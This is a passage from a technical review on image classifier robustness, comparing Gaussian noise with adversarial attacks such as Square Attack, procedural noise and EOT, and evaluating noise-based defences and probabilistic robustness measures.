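| Draws without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Closest flat boundary still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.275 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.40 |
| 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.58 |

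If 1,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image produce no errors, there could still be an error about 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. A million times as many error-free draws would only about double the distance to the nearest possible error, and it would take about 4 × 10²³ draws to rule out a flat boundary within a distance of 1.

Raising σ is much more efficient. A thousand draws without an error at σ = 0.4 would rule out a flat boundary within 1.1. But most classifiers make some errors in noise that strong. The boundary would also have to stay flat over a larger region, since the noisy copies would be about 22 away from the original image.

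All these distances assume a flat boundary. Without that assumption, no number of draws gives a minimum distance to the nearest error.

### Estimating much rarer failures

Researchers can estimate very low error rates without waiting for a failure to occur by chance. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) adapted adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The method uses a margin s, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the original label. The classifier makes an error when s is zero or higher.

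1. Draw 10,000 perturbed copies of the image and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that only the highest tenth of the copies exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the surviving copies to get back to 10,000.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps that respect the noise distribution, rejecting any step that takes s below the level.
5. Repeat from the new copies with a higher level until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

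Estimating an error rate of 10⁻¹² takes about 12 rounds. The method partly resembles an attack, because it uses the classifier's scores to identify which copies are getting closer to an error.

Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found violations of all 172. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest despite using 10¹⁰ draws, and took about 3 minutes per property, compared with about 3 seconds for splitting. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the two methods' results agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work.

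These experiments used uniform noise within an L∞ budget instead of Gaussian noise, so any error was an adversarial example within that budget.

Splitting never finishes if there are no errors to find, so Webb and colleagues stop it at a minimum probability, which in one experiment was exp(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. For Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, a flat boundary would have to be 2.2 away to give an error rate that low, so in principle the method could detect flat boundaries well beyond the usual L2 budgets. But Webb and colleagues warn against relying on the method where there is a capable adversary, because the nearest errors may occupy a region whose probability is below the minimum, or even exactly zero.

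Later methods need fewer passes through the network. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, replace only the lowest-scoring copy in each round and typically keep two copies. For an error rate p, the number of passes then grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p. To test whether the error rate is below 10⁻³⁰, with a 1 per cent risk of wrongly approving the network, their procedure needs at most 167 rounds of about 50 passes each. That risk is exact only if each replacement copy is independent of the others, and the random steps make the copies only approximately independent.

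*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the gradient to guide the random steps. On a linear model with a known failure probability of 10⁻¹², this was clearly more accurate than methods without gradients for the same amount of computation. When the probability was 10⁻⁶, the advantage was smaller, and it disappeared with a large amount of computation.

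Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, replace the margin with a learned measure of how close an image is to known failures. They estimate that measuring an error rate of 10⁻⁵ to within 10 per cent takes about 10 million passes with plain sampling and 100,000 with splitting. On MNIST, the learned measure reduced the average error of the estimate by a factor of 400 to 500 compared with a tuned conventional version. All these methods improve the estimate of μ, but converting μ into a distance still requires knowing the shape of the boundary.

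### An MNIST network that breaks the rule

Ford and colleagues found that the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error fails for an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had made robust to small attacks by adversarial training. In Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, this network was much less accurate than an ordinary one.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
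|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| The same noise, kept only along 100 main directions | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Pepper noise, which blots out random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Random small shifts of the pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The likely reason is that the network learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, treating dark values as black and bright ones as white. If the threshold is 0.5, an L∞ attack with a budget below 0.5 can't push a pure black or white pixel across it. Gaussian noise has no such limit, and at σ = 0.3 it moves about 5 per cent of these pixels across the threshold, or about 37 of the 784 in a digit. The decision boundary is then far from flat, because it is distant in the directions the attack can use and much closer in others. Thresholding depends on pixels being almost all black or white, so it would not work on photographs.

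Other evidence also suggests that error sets can be more complicated than a half-space. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes an attempt to calculate the error rate of an MNIST network with only two layers of 20 units. The method covers the error set with half-spaces, each touching it at a point where the noise is locally most likely to produce an error. A flat boundary would need only one half-space, but this network needed a huge number. Its boundary therefore can't be perfectly flat, although many slight kinks could have the same effect without moving the nearest error much.

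*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) suggests a more serious departure from a flat boundary. When it added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to adversarial images made from a handwritten 1, the attacker's chosen label quickly became less common. With a flat boundary, at least half of the noisy copies would keep that label at any σ. The paper also describes the errors of more complicated networks as lying in sharp cones. If the tip of a narrow cone points at the clean image, an attack can reach the tip but noise seldom lands inside the cone, so the flat-boundary formula will overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

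### Why random tests can still hide vulnerability

Sutton and colleagues argue that a classifier can be vulnerable to a small harmful perturbation yet hardly ever fail under random noise, so random testing will not detect the vulnerability. This appears to contradict Ford and colleagues, but most of the disagreement comes from differences in the noise levels they consider.

Sutton and colleagues fixed the length of the noise at up to ten times that of the attack, whereas Ford and colleagues fixed the error rate and used whatever σ produced it. For a flat boundary at a distance of 0.25, an error rate of 1 per cent requires σ = 0.107, however many channels the image has. Noise ten times as long as the attack is spread over so many channels that σ is only 0.045 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.006 on a 224 by 224 photograph, which is less than two grey levels per channel. At either of these values,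 a flat boundary would produce practically no errors.

The same formula therefore predicts both results. A noise test gives useful information about a flat boundary at distance r when σ is at least about a third of r. At much lower σ, the test will find no errors, but this is not evidence that the classifier is safe. A tester can raise σ until errors appear and then estimate the distance, but Sutton and colleagues are right that a classifier that is easy to attack can make no errors at a low σ.

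### Comparing different networks

If noise accuracy predicted adversarial accuracy across networks, researchers could rank classifiers with the noise test, which takes less compute. The evidence from Ford and colleagues is mixed. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training each increased both the tolerated σ and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training increased σ more, and adversarial training increased the distance more.

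As a result, the two tests can rank the same networks differently. On the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark, the ordinary network labelled 59.3 per cent of images with shot noise correctly, the adversarially trained network 82.8 per cent, and a network trained with Gaussian noise (up to σ = 0.1) 91.8 per cent. The network trained with noise also beat the adversarially trained one on speckle and impulse noise, but adversarial training gave more protection against attacks.

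A classifier can also be accurate in noise but resist attacks very poorly. A few-shot classifier that Lee and colleagues trained without perturbed images stayed above 87 per cent accuracy in Gaussian noise up to a strength of 0.15, but fell to 40.4 per cent under attack. All this evidence comes from a handful of networks, which are too few to estimate a correlation and were deliberately trained in different ways. Noise accuracy may be a better guide to attack resistance among networks trained in the same way.

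Average accuracy also loses information that the distance formula needs. An error rate of 1 per cent over a whole test set could mean that every image is misclassified in 1 per cent of noise draws, or that 1 per cent of images are always misclassified and the rest never are. At σ = 0.1 and with a flat boundary, the nearest error would be about 0.23 from every image in the first case, but could be much farther from most images in the second. Estimating distances from noise therefore requires measuring the error rate separately for each image, as Ford and colleagues did.

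## What lies between random noise and a worst-case attack?

Random perturbations can do almost as much damage as a gradient-based attack if someone selects among them, builds on the ones that help, or gives them a suitable pattern. Gaussian noise is weak because its values are independent and a noise test uses a random draw without selecting among alternatives. Fawzi and colleagues studied the middle ground by starting with an attack and confining it to a random subspace. Another approach is to start with noise and add one advantage at a time.

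### Keeping the worst of many draws

The simplest advantage is selection. Someone draws k noisy copies of an image and counts the image as misclassified if the classifier gets any of them wrong, as Sutton and colleagues did with 2,000 draws. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − Φ(−r/σ))ᵏ.

The reach of k noise draws is the distance at which at least one of them produces an error half the time. It grows very slowly with k, roughly as σ√(2 ln k). An attack with the same L2 norm as the noise reaches σ√d.

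| Draws | Reach | Share of the attack's reach, CIFAR-10 | Share of the attack's reach, 224 by 224 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| 1 million | 4.8σ | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 billion | 6.1σ | 10.9% | 1.6% |

Going from a thousand draws to a billion does not even double the reach.

Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured the effect of selection on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Their baseline randomly added or subtracted 16 grey levels in every channel. With so many channels, the component of this sign noise towards the boundary is close to normal, with a standard deviation of 16/255, even though the noise itself isn't Gaussian.

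Inception v3 misclassified 22.3 per cent of the clean photographs, and a median of 27.0 per cent when the researchers added a single noise pattern. When they tried 10,000 patterns on each photograph, at least one caused an error on 46.8 per cent. Choosing the worst of 10,000 patterns instead of using just one therefore raised the added errors from about 5 to about 25 percentage points. More than 60 per cent of the photographs were barely affected by sign noise in any of the five networks tested.

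### Building on each success

Independent draws waste what earlier draws have revealed. Random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s, makes a random change, keeps it if it helps and discards it otherwise. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) turned this into an attack in *Square Attack*. The attack uses the classifier's scores but not its gradients. The version for an L∞ budget ε has five steps:

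1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and reset its shift to +ε or −ε, choosing one sign at random for each colour channel.
3. Classify the result and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.
4. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise restore the old pixels.
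5. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the margin drops below zero or the limit on queries runs out.

On a 224 by 224 photograph, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 pixels over 10,000 queries.

A linear classifier with weights of equal size shows why feedback helps so much. Suppose the boundary is 0.25 away from such a photograph and ε is 0.05. A pattern of random signs crosses the boundary once about 50.6 per cent of the signs push the image toward it. Only about one independent draw in 3.5 million reaches that share. A search that changes some of the signs and keeps only the changes that help can reach it in small steps.

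Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a version with no visual pattern, which started from random values and changed scattered pixels with independent signs. With ε = 0.05, this attack had a failure rate of 0.0 per cent on ResNet-50 in a test with 1,000 ImageNet images, and needed an average of 393 queries. In the experiment by Co and colleagues, 10,000 independent patterns at a slightly larger ε (0.063) caused errors on only about 40 per cent of the photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The two experiments used different images and probably different trained copies of the network, but the gap is too large for that to explain, and came from the first attack's use of feedback to guide its random changes.

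The stripes and squares then reduced the average number of queries the attack needed from 393 to 73, and the median from 132 to 11. A version of the attack for L2 budgets failed on only 0.7 per cent of images for ResNet-50 with perturbations of length 5. Gaussian noise of that length has σ = 0.013, or about three grey levels.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that random search converges to a point where the gradient is close to zero. The proof requires a smooth loss, leaves out the attack budget and applies to a variant in which every pixel of the square gets its own sign. It therefore explains why the method makes progress, but doesn't guarantee that the method finds the nearest error.

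### Random search compared with PGD

PGD and Square Attack both defeat ordinary networks almost completely. They differ more on networks with gradient masking, where following the gradients can fail to find nearby errors. The table shows the accuracy left after each attack. The adversarially trained network, from Mądry and colleagues, was trained on MNIST against L∞ attacks but is tested here with L2 attacks. The other two networks use defences that constrain their scores during training.

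| Network | Budget | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, MNIST | L2, 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| Adversarially trained, MNIST | L2, 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | L∞, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

On the adversarially trained network, random search found far more errors than 100 runs of PGD. Ford and colleagues had found that a network of this kind kept 78.2 per cent accuracy in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3. Even after clipping, the L2 norm of that noise is more than twice the attack budget of 2.5. Testing with PGD here greatly understated the gap between the errors caused by noise and those found by random search.

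PGD outperforms Square Attack, given enough restarts, on networks whose gradients are only partly misleading. It found more errors on three of the four networks with constrained scores, although it needed 10,000 restarts on the MNIST networks. Against L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3, the network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept 88.25 per cent accuracy under Square Attack and 88.13 per cent under the best gradient-based attack known at the time.

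Square Attack is still used as one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test suite from 2020 that *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes as designed for reliable evaluation of robustness. However, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) reports that attacks without gradients could not reliably mislead its detector at budgets up to 8/255. The detector flags images unlike the training data and bases its decision on many noisy copies of each image, so the result may not apply to an ordinary classifier.

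An attacker can also optimise the noise distribution for a particular network while still drawing each sample at random. Bibi and colleagues used their formulas for a network's average output to choose parameters for Gaussian noise that make it cause errors. They also did this for noise that affects only a set share of the pixels.

### Why a pattern can make noise stronger

Correlations between noise values can make the noise more damaging, even without any selection or feedback. Fourier analysis, which represents an image as a sum of waves, helps explain why. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, while Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency.

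Franceschi and colleagues' theorem for correlated noise shows how much concentrating noise in a band of frequencies can change its effect. Let u again be the direction from the image straight to a flat boundary. Suppose the band contains a share b of all the waves but a share a of the squared length of u. Noise confined to the band then has a component towards the boundary √(a/b) times as large as that of independent noise with the same L2 norm. With b = 5 per cent and a = 45 per cent, the component is three times as large. If independent noise causes errors in 3 of 10 million draws, the concentrated noise causes them in about 5 per cent of draws. Noise in a band to which the classifier is mostly insensitive has less effect than independent noise.

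Convolutional networks can be sensitive to correlated noise because their filters combine neighbouring pixels. Independent changes partly cancel within a filter, while changes with the same sign can add up. Square Attack exploits this by changing square blocks of pixels. In one comparison, the attack needed 73 queries on average when each square had a single sign for each colour, and 153 when the signs were independent.

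Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested networks on images with a single wave of fixed L2 norm added. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, certain waves with a norm of 24 reduced accuracy to below 10 per cent, although people could still recognise the objects. With Gaussian noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 44.9 per cent accuracy over the five ImageNet-C levels, which have norms from 31 to 147. Even if 24 is the norm per colour channel, the wave's total norm is 42, which is smaller than the noise norm at every level except the mildest.

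Low-frequency noise is not always the most harmful kind, but it is a particular weakness of networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples, which learn to ignore fine detail and rely more on gradual changes across the image. Yin and colleagues filtered Gaussian noise to keep only a narrow band of the lowest frequencies and rescaled it to a fixed norm. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors in this noise as either of the specially trained networks. In high-frequency noise of the same norm, the specially trained networks did far better.

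Frequency explains only part of the difference between noise and attacks. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of an ordinary network, like Gaussian noise, were spread about evenly across frequencies. The strength of such an attack comes from how its frequency components combine, which a frequency spectrum does not show. Training on noise that matches the spectrum of a real disturbance can also make a network worse at handling that disturbance. When the researchers trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent.

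### Noise patterns from computer graphics

Co and colleagues tested Perlin noise and Gabor noise, two patterns that graphics programs use to draw textures such as marble or cloud. Perlin noise assigns random slopes to the points of a coarse grid and blends them smoothly. The researchers passed the result through a sine function to produce winding bands. Gabor noise adds up many small striped patches at random positions. Each pattern has four parameters, which the researchers set at random without using the classifier.

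The table shows how many photographs Inception v3 misclassified when the same pattern was added to all of them. No pattern changed any pixel by more than 16 grey levels per channel.

| Noise | Weakest pattern | Median pattern | Strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

At least one of 1,000 Perlin noise patterns fooled Inception v3 on 93.6 per cent of the photographs, compared with 46.8 per cent for 10,000 random sign patterns. The Perlin patterns were not larger, because random sign noise changes every channel by the full 16 grey levels, and before the final clipping no perturbation within that budget has a larger L2 norm. Sign noise was equally weak every time, while the effect of Perlin noise varied a lot, so an attacker gains more by selecting among Perlin patterns.

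Feedback reduced the number of queries further. Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results to choose what to try next, and needed fewer than 10 queries on average for a successful attack. Each query is very informative because the search covers only four parameters, but the attack can't find errors that need a pattern those parameters can't produce.

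The strongest patterns also worked across networks. One Perlin pattern caused error rates of 86.7 per cent on VGG-19, 77.4 per cent on ResNet-50 and 45.9 per cent on an Inception-ResNet network trained on adversarial examples from several models. On that last network, broad bands worked better than narrow ones, which fits the low-frequency weakness that Yin and colleagues found. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) reports even stronger attacks of this kind.

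These comparisons hold the norm constant, but visibility can still vary. Co and colleagues point out that low-frequency patterns are more conspicuous than high-frequency ones of the same norm, so a person might notice a Perlin pattern sooner than independent noise.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

Probabilistic robustness lies between noise accuracy and adversarial accuracy. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey et al., 2022) defines an image as passing if the classifier is right on at least a fraction 1 − ρ of random perturbations. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier may be wrong on up to 1 per cent of them. As ρ approaches zero, the requirement approaches worst-case robustness, except that it still ignores errors with zero probability.

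Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so Robey and colleagues minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. CVaR equals the ordinary average loss at ρ = 1 and approaches the maximum loss as ρ shrinks toward 0.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a different family of averages:

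(E[Lᑫ])^(1/q).

Here L is the loss on a randomly perturbed image and E is the average over perturbations. The measure equals the mean loss at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows, because raising the losses to a high power makes the largest ones dominate. Suppose the loss is 10 on one draw in a thousand and 0.1 on the rest. The measure is then 0.11 at q = 1, 5.0 at q = 10 and 9.3 at q = 100. But if plain sampling misses the rare high loss, every sampled loss is 0.1 and so is the estimate, however large q is.

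Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on such measures, using 229 models and seven datasets. The table shows five versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An image passes if the network correctly labels at least 99 per cent of its copies with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per channel. AT-PR is a variant of adversarial training that aims at probabilistic robustness. The last column is the published pass rate multiplied by clean accuracy.

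| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Pass rate, images correct when clean | Pass rate, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also improves probabilistic robustness, and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it. Their conclusion depends on excluding images that the network misclassifies without noise. They exclude these images because consistently giving a wrong answer isn't robustness. That is reasonable, but it hides the loss of clean accuracy. If these images count as failures, the adversarially trained network has the lowest pass rate in the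 table, below even the ordinary network.

Adversarial training has a clearer advantage in stronger noise. With uniform noise of up to 0.12, the ordinary network correctly classified an average of 47.1 per cent of noisy copies, and the adversarially trained network 94.9 per cent, counting only images that each network had classified correctly without noise. If the images each network misclassified without noise are counted as failures, the figures fall to about 45 and 80 per cent.

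### When a small share of failures is acceptable

Probabilistic measures suit systems that face random variation but no attacker. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, notes that adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Guarding against all of them may reduce accuracy on the images a system actually receives.

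*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that worst-case robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy and require arbitrarily many more training examples. It also shows that, for some classes of problems, probabilistic robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning and can be achieved with almost no loss of accuracy, however small ρ is. It does not show that image classification is one of these problems.

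The acceptable ρ depends on how often the system runs. A camera system that classifies 30 frames a second makes 108,000 decisions an hour, so a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean about 1,000 errors an hour. The random perturbations in the test also have to resemble those that occur in use. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of robustness for cases where nobody knows their distribution.

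An attacker looks for the perturbations that the test excludes. In PRBench, the ordinary network passed on 89.8 per cent of the images it had classified correctly, yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. If the boundary is flat and the noise is uniform, up to 0.03 per channel, an image must be about 0.04 from the boundary to pass at ρ = 1 per cent. Reducing ρ to one in a billion raises this distance to about 0.10. A sign attack with the same limit per channel can reach a boundary up to 1.66 away.

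An attacker may not need gradients or scores. If 1 per cent of noisy copies fool the classifier, an attacker who keeps submitting new ones has a 50 per cent chance of success within 69 attempts and a 99 per cent chance within 459.

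## Can Gaussian noise be used to defend against attacks?

Gaussian noise gives some protection against attacks, and the amount depends on how the noise is used. Training on noisy images, called noise augmentation, can move the decision boundary somewhat farther from the images. Adding noise when the classifier is in use disrupts attackers who don't account for it or can't make many queries. Randomized smoothing classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies and has a proven guarantee, but only against small L2 perturbations.

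### Training on noisy images

In an early comparison, noise augmentation performed poorly as a defense relative to adversarial training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* trained maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, to classify MNIST digits. It then attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 0.25 per pixel.

| Training | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
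|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The differences between the first three rows are small enough to be chance variation between training runs. Adversarial training cut the errors by four fifths, but the test used the same one-step attack as the training. A stronger attack would probably have caused more errors. Neither type of noise was Gaussian, but with 784 pixels, Gaussian noise of the same strength would probably have had a similar effect.

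According to the paper, the network learns little from a randomly perturbed image because it is often no harder to classify than the clean one, and sometimes easier. Adversarial training in effect searches the same set of perturbations and trains only on the hardest.

By the flat-boundary formula, a network classifies roughly 99 per cent of noisy copies correctly once the boundary is 2.3σ from the original image. For the random ±0.25 noise, that distance is 0.58, while an FGSM perturbation with the same change per pixel has a length of 7. Training can succeed completely on the noisy images and still leave the boundary close enough for the attack to cross easily.

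Ford and colleagues found that noise training made networks moderately harder to attack, but their noise level and attack were both more favourable to noise training than those in the MNIST experiment. They drew σ at random up to 0.4, and a network with 99 per cent accuracy at σ = 0.4 would have its boundary about 0.93 away. They searched for errors only up to a distance of 1, so a gain of that size shows up clearly.

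Sutton and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their two-class CIFAR-10 problems, training with even large random perturbations did not seem to reduce susceptibility to attack significantly, and it greatly lowered accuracy. Their main experiment counted an image as susceptible if the attack succeeded at any distance up to 5, so an image whose distance to the boundary grew from 0.3 to 0.9 would still count as susceptible. They also used a cut-down version of VGG, while Ford and colleagues trained a much larger Wide ResNet for 200 epochs. A small network has less capacity to learn the noisy images without losing accuracy on the clean ones.

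The three results are compatible if noise training adds roughly one to three times σ to the distance an attack must move an image to cause an error. That would help against an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5, but hardly at all against one with a budget of 5 or 7. None of the experiments varied σ, the attack and the network separately, so this explanation remains untested.

### Gains and losses on other distortions

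Noise training defends better against random corruption. When Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 with noise, its average accuracy on the ImageNet-C distortions other than Gaussian noise rose from 45.0 to 52.6 per cent. They applied the distortions in memory and could not run all of them. The gains extended well beyond noise, but accuracy fell on two distortions.

| Distortion | Ordinary training | Noise training |
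|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Noise-trained and adversarially trained networks rely more than ordinary ones on gradual changes across a picture. Fog and low contrast weaken these changes but leave fine detail in place. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe contrast change, an adversarially trained network was 55.3 per cent accurate, compared with 85.7 per cent for an ordinary one.

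Rusak and colleagues, whose tuned noise training had already done well on ImageNet-C, then trained a second, small network to produce the noise. It learned the distribution of independent noise that most increased the classifier's errors, while the classifier learned to classify images correctly despite that noise. This raised accuracy on the benchmark again. The method borrows the idea of adversarial training, but it optimises the distribution and still draws each sample at random, so it prepares a network for difficult noise rather than for a perturbation crafted for one image.

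Training on noisy images also does not fully protect a classifier against the same kind of noise in new images. The CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5 per cent on noisy test images.

### Why noise can undo a crafted perturbation

Adding noise to an image just before classifying it can restore the right answer, because an attack that changes the image as little as possible leaves it barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this defence against such attacks, which reduced undefended networks to zero accuracy. A well-chosen amount of noise brought accuracy back to about 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 70 per cent on ImageNet, not far below the 93.6 and 76.1 per cent achieved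 on unattacked images.

Adding uniform noise, reducing the number of colour levels and applying several kinds of compression all gave similar results to Gaussian noise at similar L2 distortion, so the amount of change mattered far more than its type.

If the boundary near the attacked image were flat, noise would move at most half of the noisy copies back to the correct side. Recovering 85 per cent therefore requires the wrong region to be narrower than a flat boundary would make it, at least around images that an attack has only just pushed into it. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the classifier's output was unusually sensitive to small changes at such images. Similarly, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) write in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* that noise protects an image well when the errors around it lie in thin filaments, because a random push moves it out of the filament,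 and poorly when they form one large cluster.

The simplest way for an attacker to respond is to push the image a little farther past the decision boundary. The defender then needs stronger noise to bring it back, which also causes more errors. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that such attacks could still be imperceptible. They also tested an attacker who knew that the defence used some perturbation but not which one. The attacker assumed Laplace noise, which produces large values more often than Gaussian noise, and made a single adjustment for it. Accuracy with the Gaussian defence fell from 92.5 per cent on clean images to 23.8 per cent under this attack. An attacker allowed unlimited adjustments could reduce it to zero.

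They conclude that noise gives almost no protection against attackers who adapt to it, unless the network was also trained with that noise. Adding noise before every convolutional layer protected a network better than adding it to the input alone.

### Attacks that can only send queries

Noise at test time works better against an attacker who can't see inside the model. Such an attacker has to learn about the boundary by submitting images and comparing the answers. One common method estimates the slope of the loss from two nearby queries, using

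(ℓ(x + βu) − ℓ(x)) / β,

where u is a random direction and β is a small step. If the classifier adds fresh noise to every query, the two losses differ partly because the noise differs, and dividing by a small β magnifies that error.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. On CIFAR-10 images, this made the classifier's margin, the gap between the probabilities of the right label and the most likely wrong one, vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. Suppose an attacker's test step changes the true margin by 0.001. The difference between two noisy readings has a standard deviation of about 0.057, more than fifty times the change the attacker wants to measure. The attacker would have to repeat each query about 3,200 times and average the results to make the error as small as that change.

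Attackers who see only the final label have a related problem, because they work along the decision boundary, where slight noise often changes the label. In four such attacks on CIFAR-10, between 19 and 39 per cent of queries returned a different label from the one the noise-free network would have given, compared with 2.1 per cent on clean images.

The defence reduced the average success rate of six query attacks on ImageNet from 87.9 to 10.0 per cent, with an L2 budget of 5 and 20,000 queries per image. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 75.5 per cent. At σ = 0.02, it fell to 73.9 per cent on ImageNet and by nearly 4 points on CIFAR-10, where the images are smaller.

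Byun and colleagues also tested an attacker who sends each query several times and takes the most common answer. They used HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only labels, against a CIFAR-10 network.

| Repeats of each query | Total queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.7% |
| 5 | 50,000 | 29.3% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 34.9% |
| 20 | 200,000 | 46.6% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 31.0% |

Without the noise, the attack succeeded on 89.2 per cent of images with 10,000 queries. With the noise, twenty times as many queries recovered about half of that success rate. Repeating each query five times lowered the success rate to 18.2 per cent when the total was 10,000 queries. With 200,000 queries, repeating was clearly better than not repeating, and the success rate was still rising, so the table does not establish an upper limit for an attacker who makes more queries.

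Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging can't fully defeat the defence, because the average output over noisy copies differs from the output on the clean image. This difference exists in any nonlinear network, but it helps the defender little. The attacker has to fool the noisy classifier rather than the noise-free one, and the average describes how the noisy classifier usually behaves.

The noise does not defend against attacks crafted on another network. Noise alone also could not stop an attack that combined queries with gradients from substitute models. When Byun and colleagues added adversarial training as well, the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 42.4 per cent. They recommend small noise as a supplementary defence when the model's parameters are secret.

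### Attacks that average over the noise

An attacker who can compute gradients needs far fewer repeats. Expectation over transformation (EOT) draws m noise samples at each step, computes the gradient of the loss for each noisy copy and follows the average:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ + ηⱼ, y) ) ).

Here ηⱼ is the j-th noise draw, and the other symbols mean the same as in PGD. Averaging over the m copies shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of √m and keeps the part common to all copies. The resulting perturbation causes errors for most noise draws instead of one.

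Often the attacker doesn't need to average over several random draws at each step. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues re-attacked five randomised defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT. They used one random draw per step and no more gradient computations in total, adjusting the step size where needed. The attacks still succeeded on between 96.1 and 100 per cent of images. PGD takes many small steps, each with new randomness, so it averages over the noise across steps.

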